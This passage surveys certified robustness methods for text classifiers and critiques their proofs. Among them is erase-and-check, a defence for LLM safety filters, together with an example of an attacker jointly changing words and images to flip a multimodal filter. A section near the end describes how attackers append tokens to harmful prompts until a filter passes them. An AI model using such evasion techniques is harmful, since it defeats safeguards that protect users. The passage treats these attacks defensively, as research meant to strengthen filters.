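On AG News, the method certified 38.80% of articles at distance one and 13.93% at distance two. It was four to seven orders of magnitude faster at verification than the existing methods tested, none of which could verify beyond distance one. Part of the shortfall may be unavoidable. "It is now working" and "It is not working" differ by one character, so a classifier that labels both correctly cannot be certified at distance one on either.

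The formula covers convolutional ReLU classifiers that sum over positions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues believe they can extend it to more complex models, but a Transformer poses two problems. Its attention layers can have the unbounded slopes described above. A Transformer also adds a position vector to every token, so in a character-level model, inserting one character near the start of a text changes the input vectors of all the characters after it.

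### One proof for one set of weights

Xu and colleagues trained a small one-layer Transformer from scratch, without the usual normalisation. A certificate for this network does not apply to a standard version of it, or to BERT or any other pre-trained model that people fine-tune to classify text. So far, certified training has been a way to build different models that are easier to prove robust.

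Fine-tuning a certified classifier invalidates its certificates, even if the architecture stays the same and test accuracy improves. Recomputing them with the new weights is quick with interval bound propagation (IBP), but many may be lost if the fine-tuning used only the ordinary loss, since IBP certified almost nothing for the Transformer that Xu and colleagues trained that way.

A proof could in principle allow for small changes to the weights. Xu and colleagues' software can treat weights as inputs that vary within a range, and they used this to bound how much the training loss of a small image classifier could change near its final weights. They did not certify text predictions this way. Such a proof would still hold after ordinary fine-tuning only if the weights stayed within the chosen range.

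Somani ties the proof more directly to the network and prompts it covers. After installing the programs, Somani froze every weight outside them and recorded a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the frozen weights does. The list of 1,280 prompts also has a hash. Anyone with the files can use the hashes to check that they have the right prompts and the right network, which Somani describes as "a calibrated artifact, not the unmodified model".

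## Randomised smoothing with Gaussian noise: from votes to a radius

Randomised smoothing needs only the size of the majority in its vote over randomly altered copies of the input, and not a rule for every operation in the network, as bound propagation does.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derives the standard radius for Gaussian noise. Lécuyer and colleagues had already proved a smaller one using tools from differential privacy. Both groups worked with images, but the theorem covers any vector input. For a text, that vector can be its token embeddings joined end to end.

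### Shifting the noise until the vote ties

Let f be the base classifier and let ε be random noise whose coordinates are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest.

Suppose f returns "positive" for 90% of the noisy copies of a review. Then g returns "positive" too. Moving x by a small vector δ moves all the noisy copies by δ. Their new distribution overlaps heavily with the old one, so the share of positive votes cannot drop below half. The certified radius is the length of the shortest shift that could bring that share down to half.

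Write p_A for the winning class's probability at x and r for the length of δ. With two classes, the derivation goes as follows.

1. Many different classifiers have the same p_A at x. Among them, look for the one whose winning class loses the most votes when the noise moves from x to x + δ. If that classifier keeps its majority, so does every other.
2. At any point z, the density of the shifted noise divided by the density of the original noise is exp((δ·(z − x) − r²/2)/σ²). This ratio rises in the direction of δ and stays constant at right angles to it.
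3. The worst classifier gives the winning class a region that contains a share p_A of the original noise and as little of the shifted noise as possible. That region consists of the points with the lowest ratios. In any other region, one could exchange a part with high ratios for an equally probable part with low ratios, and the shifted probability would fall. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from the theory of statistical tests.
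4. Because the ratio rises along δ, the region is a half-space, bounded by a flat surface perpendicular to δ. Its boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function.
5. After the shift, the boundary is only σΦ⁻¹(p_A) − r from the new centre. The winning class therefore keeps a probability of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).
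6. The vote ties when this probability is one half, which happens at r = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

For p_A = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28. A shift of half σ leaves the winning class with at least 78% of the votes, a shift of σ leaves at least 61%, and a tie first becomes possible at 1.28σ. With σ = 0.4, the radius is 0.51.

With more than two classes, let p_B be the runner-up's probability. The same argument with a half-space on the far side shows that the runner-up can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). Setting this equal to the winning class's lowest probability gives

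R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

People often replace p_B with 1 − p_A, its largest possible value, which reduces the formula to the two-class one. This simpler version certifies nothing if p_A is at most one half, as *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out. With p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.25, the full formula still gives a radius of 0.27σ.

### Any base classifier will do

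The derivation does not depend on how f works. f can be a Transformer, a lookup table or even a random function, and its architecture affects the radius only through the class probabilities. Cohen and colleagues explain this in a footnote by citing a later result that Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed class probability, as a function of x, has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ for any f. This bound therefore holds even when f uses dot-product attention, which has no global Lipschitz constant itself.

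Randomised smoothing does not overcome Ataei's hardness result for attention heads, because its certificate covers the smoothed classifier rather than the base network. The base network may still switch from positive to negative after a tiny change to x, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy the smoothed classifier.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that p_A and p_B alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, since the half-space classifier has exactly these probabilities and its majority vote changes just beyond R. A particular network's true radius can be much larger, though. For example, a classifier on a line might return "negative" between −0.61 and 0.61 and "positive" everywhere else. At 0, with σ = 1, "positive" gets 54% of the votes, which certifies a radius of 0.1. Moving away from 0 in either direction only increases that share, so the smoothed classifier returns "positive"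 everywhere.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the input and choose the most frequent class.
2. Run f on n = 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes k for that class.
3. Compute a lower limit on p_A with the Clopper–Pearson method. The limit is the probability p at which k or more votes out of n would occur with probability α, here 0.001.
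4. If the limit is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 uses fresh samples because choosing a class and measuring its lead on the same votes would exaggerate the lead. For example, if two classes are exactly tied, the more frequent one in any sample has at least half the votes. A wrong choice in step 1 rarely does harm, because the procedure nearly always abstains if the chosen class has a true probability below one half. In that case, its lower limit exceeds one half with probability at most α.

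If 990 of 1,000 votes agree, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit on the winning class's probability is 0.976, and with σ = 0.4 the radius is 0.79. Treating the observed 99% as the true probability would give a radius of 0.93, but without any guarantee.

The best possible outcome is a unanimous vote. All n votes agree with probability pⁿ, so the limit solves pⁿ = α and equals α^(1/n). For α = 0.001:

| Unanimous votes | Lower limit on p_A | Radius | Radius at σ = 0.4 |
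|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.871 | 1.13σ | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 1.52 |

The number of samples therefore caps the radius, however robust the classifier is. Certifying any radius takes at least ten unanimous votes. Beyond that, the cap grows very slowly, and 2,000 times as many samples raise it by a factor of 3.4. A radius of 4σ takes about 220,000 unanimous votes, and one of 5σ takes about 24 million.

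*LipNeXt* (2026), which favours deterministic certificates, objects that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it requires many more samples. The increase needed is smaller than this suggests. At 100,000 samples, reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the cap only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Doubling the samples restores the cap, although no finite number of samples brings α to zero.

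The amount of computation is a more practical problem. *RRISE* (2026) puts it at over 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying 50,000 photographs from the 1,000-class ImageNet collection, with 100,000 samples per photograph. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, avoid most of the network runs by approximating the network as linear near the input and sampling from the resulting distribution of class probabilities. The confidence limit then accounts for sampling error but not approximation error, which would need its own bound for the certificate to be sound.

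### Abstaining on ordinary inputs

Returning a class without a radius takes less computation than returning both. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure compares the two most frequent classes and abstains if the lead could be due to chance. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 reduced abstentions from 12% to 1% of images and raised accuracy from 65% to 69%.

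An attacker can make abstentions much more common without leaving the certified ball. If p_A is 0.9 at the original input, a shift of 1.2σ may reduce the winning class's share to 53%. The exact vote still has the same winner, as the certificate guarantees, but with a sample of 100 the classifier will almost always abstain because the vote is too close. A spam filter built this way would need a rule for messages on which it abstains, and an attacker could exploit a rule that lets them through.

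### Training for noise, and how much of it

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier gives consistent answers on noisy inputs. Ordinary training does not prepare a classifier for these inputs, which look nothing like the training data. In d dimensions, the noise has a length of about σ√d, which is about 50 for a 20-token text with 768 numbers per token and σ = 0.4. The largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify at this σ is 1.52, so the noisy copies are much further from the original than any change the certificate covers.

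Cohen and colleagues train the base classifier on noisy copies of the training data, with the same σ as in certification. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) shows how much this matters, using the same proof in every case. At a radius of 0.5, an ordinary ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 4%, compared with 52% for the same architecture trained on noise. Putting a trained denoiser in front of the unchanged ordinary classifier raised the 4% to 33%, or to 31% if the denoiser's training could not use the classifier's gradients.

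More noise permits larger radii but destroys more of the information in the input. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The table shows certified accuracy, and the column for radius 0 is accuracy on unaltered pictures:

| σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
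| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros are due to the cap on the certified radius. At σ = 0.25, even a unanimous vote across 100,000 noisy samples certifies a radius of only 0.95, so no image can be certified at a radius of 1.0.

Choosing σ separately for each input reduces the trade-off, but the theorem assumes that σ is constant throughout the ball. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) therefore uses one smoothed classifier to choose σ and another to choose the class, and certifies the smaller of the two radii. After fine-tuning and with σ chosen from 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, the method classified 70.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and certified 6.7% at a radius of 2. A fixed σ of 0.25, without that fine-tuning, gave 86.6% and 0%, and a fixed σ of 1.0 gave 48.0% and 4.9%. Certification took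 23 seconds per image instead of 14.

### Few words inside the ball

Gaussian noise can't be added directly to words, so *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) adds it to word embeddings, as part of a certificate against inserted words. On IMDB reviews, its BERT classifier had a certified accuracy of 90.8% at σ = 0.5, 88.4% at 1.0 and 84.0% at 1.5, apparently counting any positive radius. An ordinary BERT classified 91.5% of unaltered reviews correctly. Training the model directly at σ = 1.5 gave an accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing between two classes. Starting from a model already trained at σ = 0.1 raised this to 84%.

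These percentages are much higher than those for images, but the radii are distances in embedding space, where a ball of that radius may contain few or no other words. Zhang and colleagues measured the distances from 65,713 words to their nearest neighbours. In BERT's embedding space, a radius of 2 covered about 53% of the five nearest words and 11% of the fifty nearest. In the GloVe embeddings that their LSTM used, a radius of 0.2 covered about 7% of the three nearest words.

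Enlarging the ball requires more noise, which lowers accuracy. For a review with p_A = 0.9, a radius of 2 requires σ = 1.56, slightly more than the highest noise level that Zhang and colleagues tried with BERT. The radius also limits the combined change from all replacements. This total is the square root of the sum of the squared changes at each position, so four replacements that each move an embedding by 1 use up a radius of 2.

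Inserting a word is worse, because it shifts every later embedding by one place and so changes nearly the whole vector. Zhang and colleagues therefore also shuffle the embeddings at random for each vote. This removes the effect of the shift, but it also discards word order, so the vote has to treat "not good but bad" and "not bad but good" alike.

*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) adds Gaussian noise to the network's hidden layers, where the inputs are already vectors. Other methods randomly replace, mask or delete whole words instead of adding Gaussian noise, so that the certified radius can be a number of words rather than a distance between vectors.

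## Smoothing over words: random synonyms, masks and deletions

When noise acts on whole words, the original text and a changed text can produce the same altered copy. For example, if the noise hides the first word of a review, the copy is the same whether that word was "perfect" or "terrible". The base classifier votes the same way on identical copies, so an attacker can influence the vote only through copies that differ.

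Let Δ be the largest share of copies that can differ. No class can gain or lose more than Δ of the vote, so the winner is safe if its lead over the runner-up exceeds 2Δ. With two classes, this means the winner needs more than 0.5 + Δ of the vote. Random synonyms, masks and deletions give different values of Δ and cover different kinds of change. All these methods estimate the vote from samples and use a confidence limit, as in the Gaussian case.

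### Random synonyms from a known list

*SAFER* assumes an attacker who may replace every word of a text, but only with synonyms from a fixed list. A word's synonyms are the words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its own. *SAFER* itself replaces every word, independently, with a random word from a pool. The pool contains the words that a chain of synonyms connects to the original, limited to the 100 nearest.

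Suppose a word and its synonym have pools of 100 words each, 95 of them in common. Swapping one for the other changes at most 5% of the copies. For R replaced words,

Δ = 1 − q₁q₂…q_R,

where each q is the smallest share that a word's pool has in common with the pool of any permitted synonym. If every q is 0.95, two replacements give a Δ of about 0.10, so a two-class winner needs 60% of the vote. Thirteen replacements require 99%, and with fourteen no majority is large enough.

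The method can still certify IMDB reviews, which average more than 200 words, because only words from synonym chains of more than 100 words add to Δ. In a shorter chain, all the words have the same pool, so q is exactly 1 and swapping them has no effect on the vote. With a convolutional network, a limit of 20 words per pool gave 88.5% accuracy on unaltered reviews but only 65.6% certified accuracy. A limit of 100 gave 88.1% and 81.2%. At 1,000, both figures were lower, at 67.5% and 65.1%, presumably because the pools now mixed words with quite different meanings.

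With BERT, *SAFER* reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB, even though the attacker could replace every word. An ordinary BERT classified 91% of unaltered reviews correctly, but only 20.1% under attack by TextFooler. In the same set-up as *SAFER*, interval bound propagation with Jia and colleagues' training method certified 79.74% for a convolutional network, but it could not handle BERT. On Amazon product reviews, certified accuracy fell to 24.92% for *SAFER* and 14.00% for the interval method.

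These guarantees assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonym list. A single misspelling or unlisted synonym puts a text outside the perturbation set. Some attack programs choose from up to 50 synonyms per word, and others use BERT to generate substitutes during the attack.

WordDP, from *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (2021), also covers synonym substitution but limits the ratio of probabilities instead of their difference. If a permitted change can multiply or divide the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, the winning class is safe as long as its share of the vote is more than e^(2ε) times the runner-up's. With two classes and ε = 0.5, the winner needs more than about 73% of the vote. Like *SAFER*'s proof, WordDP's covers only substitutions that the defender has allowed for.

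### Masks that hide the changed words

Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, do without a synonym list. Their method, RanMASK, replaces most words with BERT's mask symbol, classifies many such copies and takes a majority vote. The attacker may replace up to d words with anything at all, including misspellings. The certificate follows from a counting argument:

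1. The text has h words, and each copy keeps k of them, chosen at random.
2. There are C(h, k) possible choices, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In C(h − d, k) of them, every kept word is an unchanged one.
3. Each choice is equally likely for the original and the changed text. If it keeps no changed word, the two copies are identical.
4. The share of copies that can differ is therefore Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k)/C(h, k).

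If an attacker changes 5 words of a 40-word text and each copy keeps 4 of the 40, a copy hides all the changed words with probability C(35, 4)/C(40, 4) = 52,360/91,390 = 0.573, so Δ is 0.427. The winning class is safe if it has more than 0.927 of the vote.

In the journal version, which has the same title, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) consider it infeasible to go through every mask. They count 1,860,480 ways to mask five words out of 20, but this treats different orders of the same five words as separate masks. There are only 15,504 different masks, and 91,390 for the 40-word example. For short texts, one could therefore run the classifier on every masked copy and get a certificate without sampling error.

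Zeng and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on masked texts and tried to certify 1,000 texts from each dataset. For each text, they used 1,000 masked copies to choose the class and 5,000 to estimate the share of copies assigned to that class, at a confidence level of 95%. The median radius below is the largest number of changed words for which they certified at least half of the texts, counting misclassified texts as failures.

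| Data | Words masked | Accuracy | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 40% | 96.2% | 1 |
| AG News | 80% | 92.0% | 3 |
| AG News | 90% | 91.1% | 5 |
| AG News | 95% | 85.8% | 5 |
| SST-2 | 30% | 92.4% | 1 |
| SST-2 | 70% | 83.3% | 2 |
| SST-2 | 80% | 81.4% | 2 |
| SST-2 | 90% | 49.6% | none |

A classifier can still identify the topic of a heavily masked news article because many different words reveal it. The sentiment of a short sentence, however, may depend on a single word such as "love", which a masking rate of 90% hides in nine copies out of ten. The remaining words then don't indicate the sentiment, and the classifier's accuracy on SST-2 drops to chance.

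### A correction that is not sound

The medians in the table depend on a correction factor, β, that makes the certificates larger. Some of the copies that show a changed word may already have voted for another class, so the winning class has no votes to lose there. Zeng and colleagues define β as the share of these copies that vote for the winning class on the original text, and prove that the class's loss is at most βΔ.

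This bound is correct, but β depends on which words the attacker changes. The certification procedure replaces β with the winning class's overall share of the vote, p, instead of searching for the worst choice of words. In the 40-word example, the condition p − pΔ > 0.5 requires a share of only 0.873, compared with 0.927 without the correction.

A classifier can satisfy this condition and still be vulnerable. Suppose five key words support the correct class. The classifier votes for that class on every copy that shows at least one of them, which is 42.7% of copies, and on 81% of the others. The correct class therefore gets 89% of the vote, and the corrected procedure certifies robustness to five changed words. Suppose an attacker then replaces the five key words, and the classifier votes for another class on every copy that shows a replacement. The correct class now gets votes only from 81%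 of the remaining 57.3% of copies, or 46% of the total, so it loses if there are only two classes.

Real classifiers may well behave somewhat like this, since a masked review is more likely to look positive if "perfect" is left visible. An attacker would choose such words, for which β is higher than p.

Zeng and colleagues supported the approximation by estimating β for 200 random choices of changed words per text and finding that its average was almost identical to p. But this average equals p for any classifier, because every mask keeps the same number of words and a random choice of changed words is therefore equally likely to overlap with each mask. The experiment thus gives no information about the attacker's best choice. In the journal version, they also argue that β is far below 1, but when a class's share is large enough for a certificate, its average β equals that share and so is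 also large.

The certificate becomes sound if β is set to 1. For 40 words with 4 kept, and with exactly known vote shares, this gives:

| Share of the vote | Radius with β = 1 | Radius with β = p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.00 | 6 | 6 |

The correction thus changes the radius by about one word. When Huang and colleagues, who developed CERT-ED, reran RanMASK on all 7,600 AG News test articles, the median radius at 90% masking was four, not five, although differences in training could also explain this. For short texts, one could benefit from β and keep the certificate sound by classifying all 91,390 masked copies, computing β for each of the 658,008 possible sets of five changed words, and using the largest value.

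Zeng and colleagues also tried masks that depend on the text. A language model estimates how likely each word is in its context, and unlikely words are masked more often because an attacker may have planted them. On SST-2 this raised accuracy under TextFooler from 12.9% to 23.4%. The certificate does not cover this version, because the proof requires every mask to be equally likely for the original and the changed text. It is also unclear whether the certificate covers the gradient-guided masks in the next section.

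Attack results for voting classifiers also need some caution, because programs such as TextFooler look for small changes in the class scores, and a nearly unanimous vote hides them. Under TextFooler on AG News, *SAFER* had an accuracy of 78.6% when the attacker saw vote shares, but 26.1% when the classifier averaged its scores. The same change lowered RanMASK's accuracy from 68.6% to 13.2% with only 5% of words masked. Zeng and colleagues recommend using averaged scores to compare defences.

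### Separate noise for each kind of edit

Text-CRS, the method of Zhang and colleagues, also covers insertions and deletions, which Hamming certificates do not. It uses a different kind of noise for each of four edits, and each certificate has its own way of measuring change:

| Edit | Noise | What the radius limits |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Random synonyms, with closer ones more likely | The total rank of the substitutes in their synonym lists |
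| Reordering | Shuffling within groups of words | The total number of places that words move |
| Insertion | A full shuffle and Gaussian noise on the embeddings | Distance in embedding space, and places moved |
| Deletion | A full shuffle and random blanking of words | The number of deleted words, and places moved |

For substitution, suppose the synonym lists have 50 entries and the vote splits 90% to 10% between two classes. The radius is then 16, so the guarantee covers an attacker who replaces 16 words with their closest synonyms or four words with their fourth-closest. This radius doesn't count words, so it isn't comparable with RanMASK's.

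On AG News with BERT and the lowest noise level, certified accuracy was 92.8% for substitution, 95.6% for reordering, 93.6% for insertion and 94.6% for deletion. An ordinary BERT classified 93.7% of unaltered articles correctly. The certified figures come from 500 articles and apparently count any positive radius, so they don't show that an attacker can insert or delete several words without changing the prediction.

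Huang and colleagues calculated how many insertions or deletions these certificates cover. Deleting the first word of a text that fills all n input positions moves n − 1 words by one place each and the empty slot by n − 1 places, a total of 2(n − 1). The published formula never allows a total above n, so for any text longer than two words it does not cover even one deletion at an arbitrary position.

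This objection applies to the formula, but a better proof can avoid it. The full shuffle discards word order, so the limit on movement is unnecessary and only the deleted words matter. Insertion still has a second problem, because the published radii in embedding space are smaller than the greatest distance between two words and so do not cover the insertion of one arbitrary word.

### Certifying edit distance by random deletion

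CERT-ED uses one kind of noise for all edits. It deletes each word independently with probability p and joins the remaining words. If an attacker inserts a word, every noisy copy from which that word has been deleted is also a possible copy of the original text, so the method doesn't need to track positions.

For r replaced words, the noise deletes all of them with probability pʳ, so Δ = 1 − pʳ. Insertions and deletions change the length of the text and need a more careful calculation, but Huang and colleagues prove that r substitutions are the worst case among all combinations of r edits. The prediction is therefore safe against r edits of any kind if the winner's lead exceeds

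2(1 − pʳ).

A vote of 95% to 5% gives a lead of 0.90. With p = 0.9, certifying five edits requires a lead of 0.82 and certifying six requires 0.94, so the certified radius is five edits.

Even when the vote is unanimous, the certified radius has a maximum that depends only on the deletion rate. This maximum is 3 edits at a deletion rate of 80%, 6 at 90%, 13 at 95% and 68 at 99%. RanMASK has almost the same limits on long texts. A long article can still be classified correctly at a higher deletion rate because it repeats its evidence, but at a given rate its maximum radius is no larger than that of a short one.

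Huang and colleagues compared the two methods with the same RoBERTa model, both at a rate of 90%:

| Data | Average words | RanMASK accuracy | RanMASK median radius | CERT-ED accuracy | CERT-ED median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 92.4% | 4 | 91.7% | 3 |
| IMDB | 231 | 86.9% | 2 | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam e-mail | 228 | 97.7% | 6 | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 97.9% | 6 | 98.3% | 6 |
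| Satirical news | 385 | 92.1% | 4 | 93.2% | 5 |

For spam and unreliable news, both median radii are at the limit of six. Raising the deletion rate to 99% increased CERT-ED's median radius on spam to 25 edits, but accuracy fell from 97.8% to 84.2%. On the longer texts, CERT-ED's radius and accuracy are no lower than RanMASK's, and it covers insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. RanMASK does better on the short AG News articles, perhaps because masks preserve the positions of the remaining words.

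Although CERT-ED certifies against insertions, it was less accurate than RanMASK under some attacks that use them. Under Clare, which inserts, replaces and merges words, its accuracy on AG News was 67.9%, compared with 77.3% for RanMASK. Each attack had ten minutes per text and counted as failed if it ran out of time. CERT-ED runs faster because it classifies shorter copies of the text, so Clare made an average of 8,891 queries against it and 4,253 against RanMASK. CERT-ED's lower accuracy may therefore reflect the larger number of queries rather than a less robust classifier.

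### Filling in the masks with a language model

RanMASK and CERT-ED train their base classifier on texts with masked or deleted words. Users of a large language model through a paid interface usually can't do this, and the model may perform badly on a text with 90% of its words missing. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024) proposes self-denoising, in which the model first fills in the masked words and then classifies the completed text.

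Filling in the masked words keeps RanMASK's proof valid if the model sees only the masked copy when it does so. Filling in and classifying then form a single base classifier that takes masked texts as input, and the proof allows any base classifier. *CluCERT* objects that nobody checks whether the filled-in words fit the original meaning. Bad guesses can lower accuracy and shrink the radius, but they do not make the certificate unsound, though soundness still requires β = 1.

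*CluCERT* changes the procedure in four ways to get larger radii with less computation, but each change means the certificate no longer applies to the original text.

A language model first shortens the text to a fixed number of important words, and the radius is measured in changes to this shortened version. Changing one word of the original may alter the model's ranking, bring in a different word and shift the others, so one change to the original can become several changes to the text that the certificate covers.

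*CluCERT* then fills the gaps with synonyms of the hidden words, mostly from WordNet, a dictionary database. These synonyms reveal information that the mask was supposed to hide. If the attacker changes "perfect" to "terrible", the gap might become "flawless" in a copy of the original and "awful" in a copy of the changed text. The counting argument fails because the two copies differ even though the mask covered the changed word.

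The next step groups the copies by meaning and counts only the votes in the largest group. Changing the text can change which group is largest, and Δ does not bound the effect on the vote. *CluCERT* includes a theorem that clustering increases the radius, but the theorem assumes that clustering raises the winner's share and lowers the others'. Even then, the increase is rounded down to a whole number of words, so it can be zero. A sound filter would have to judge each masked copy on its own and keep the rejected copies in the total.

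*CluCERT* has a factor γ that serves the same purpose as β. The proof defines γ as a worst case, but the procedure again uses the winning class's share of the vote.

The reported radii are therefore estimates of robustness, not proven limits. *CluCERT* used ChatGPT-3.5 on 2,000 texts from each dataset and shortened the texts for all methods, including RanMASK and self-denoising. GSM8K is a set of mathematical word problems.

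| Method | SST-2, average radius | AG News, average radius | GSM8K, average radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Self-denoising | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| *CluCERT* without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| *CluCERT* | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Clustering adds only about 0.1 words to the average, but the method seems to help against actual attacks. With the open model Vicuna on AG News, the TextBugger attack succeeded on 29.8% of texts against *CluCERT*, 34.4% against self-denoising and 47.1% against RanMASK. These success rates don't depend on the faulty proof.

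### Harmful prompts with added tokens

A safety filter classifies prompts to a language model as harmful or harmless. Attackers add tokens to a harmful prompt until the filter lets it through. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) proposes a defence called erase-and-check. It erases tokens in many ways, runs the filter on every result and rejects the prompt if the filter classifies any result as harmful.

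The proof is short. If the attacker has added at most d tokens and the procedure checks every version of the prompt with up to d tokens erased, one of those versions is the original harmful prompt. If the filter flags that version as harmful, the procedure rejects the attack. The certificate is deterministic, and the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts directly gives the certified accuracy.

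The number of versions to check depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For up to 20 tokens at the end, the procedure checks 21 versions, including the full prompt. For one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in a 40-token prompt, it checks 611. If the attacker can scatter tokens anywhere in that prompt, the procedure needs 10,701 checks for up to three added tokens and 760,099 for up to five.

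The guarantee covers additions only, so an attacker who rewords the harmful request can still get past the filter. It also doesn't protect harmless prompts from being rejected. If each version of a harmless prompt had an independent 1% chance of triggering the filter, 21 checks would reject 19% of such prompts. The actual rate should be lower because the versions resemble one another, but adding checks can raise it and never lower it.

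Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, extend smoothing to filters that judge text and images together. They prove that separate certificates for the text and the image do not, in general, guarantee the verdict when both change. Suppose the filter labels 90% of noisy copies "unsafe". An attacker changes some words, at least one of which is visible in 30% of the masked copies, and moves the image by one standard deviation of its Gaussian noise. At least 60% of copies would still be labelled "unsafe" if only the text changed, and at least 61% if only the image changed, so neither change alone would flip the majority verdict.

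Changing words and moving the image can together reduce the "unsafe" vote to as little as 37%. In the worst case, every copy that shows a changed word was originally classified as "unsafe", and the attack removes all these votes. The other 60 percentage points came from the 70% of copies that hide the change, 86% of which were classified as "unsafe". Moving the image cuts that 86% to 53%, which leaves 53% of 70%, or 37% of all copies.

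The general method finds this worst case with the same Neyman–Pearson argument as in the Gaussian case. For masks without an image, the worst case is exactly p − Δ. RanMASK's corrected bound, p − pΔ, is higher but uses no more information about the classifier, which confirms that it is unsound.

Delattre and colleagues set the threshold for the verdict "unsafe" much lower than a majority. With a threshold of 10%, the example above would still be certified. The drawback, as with erase-and-check, is that the filter flags more harmless content.

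### How many model calls a certificate takes

| Method | Model calls per text |
|---|---|
| RanMASK | 6,000 |
| CERT-ED | 5,000 |
| Text-CRS | 100,100 |
| Self-denoising, 1,000 copies | 2,000 |
| *CluCERT*, 1,000 copies | 1,000, plus calls to rank the words |
| Erase-and-check, up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| Erase-and-check, 3 tokens anywhere among 40 | 10,701 |

The figure for self-denoising assumes two calls per copy, one to fill it in and one to classify it. *CluCERT* avoids the first call by using a dictionary, and reports a 6.8-fold speedup.

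The time per call also varies by method. On an A100 graphics processor, certifying an IMDB review took 13.3 seconds with RanMASK and 3.3 seconds with CERT-ED, although both used 5,000 copies. Deleting 90% of a review's words leaves a copy a tenth as long, whereas masking them doesn't shorten it. If a large language model is priced by the token, deletion would cut the cost similarly, provided the model can still classify the remaining words.

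Clear cases need far fewer copies. Certifying five changed words out of 40 with β = 1 requires a lower confidence limit above 0.927. At 95% confidence, 40 unanimous votes or 98 out of 100 are enough. Thousands of copies help only when the true share is close to the required one. Anyone who stops early has to fix the number of votes beforehand or adjust the confidence limit, because checking repeatedly and stopping when the result is favourable increases the chance of a wrong certificate.

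Even when certification takes less computation, every ordinary prediction still needs a vote over randomly altered copies of the text. RanMASK and CERT-ED used 1,000 copies per prediction in their certification experiments and 100 when testing attacks. Even with 100, a company that runs a language model as a spam filter would have to classify every message 100 times, although nobody has tampered with most messages.

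## Gaussian noise inside the network combined with masked inference

RSMI (randomised smoothing with masked inference), by Moon and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise to several hidden layers and masks the words that affect the prediction most. It takes a vote over five noisy runs of the classifier and does 50 more only if the first vote is not clear enough, so it needs far fewer runs per prediction than RanMASK or CERT-ED.

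In tests, RSMI resisted attacks much better than SAFER. Moon and colleagues state a theorem that gives RSMI a certified radius, but the theorem is false. A modified version does have a certificate, with the ordinary Gaussian radius.

### From gradients to a vote

The noise comes from noise layers, which add a new random vector to the output of a chosen layer every time the network runs. RSMI classifies a text in five steps:

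1. Run the network and note the predicted class.
2. Treat that class as correct and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each token's embedding. The length of the gradient is the token's saliency, which measures how strongly a small change to the embedding would affect the loss.
3. Keep the N most salient tokens as candidates and replace the top M of them with the mask symbol.
4. Run the network five times on this masked text and count the votes. If the result passes a statistical test, return the winning class.
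5. Otherwise make 50 copies of the text, mask M randomly chosen candidates in each, and return the class with the most votes.

Suppose the gradients for "Perfect performance by the actor" have lengths 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with M = 1 and N = 2. In the first vote, all five runs hide "perfect". If there is a second vote, about half the copies hide "perfect" and the others hide "performance".

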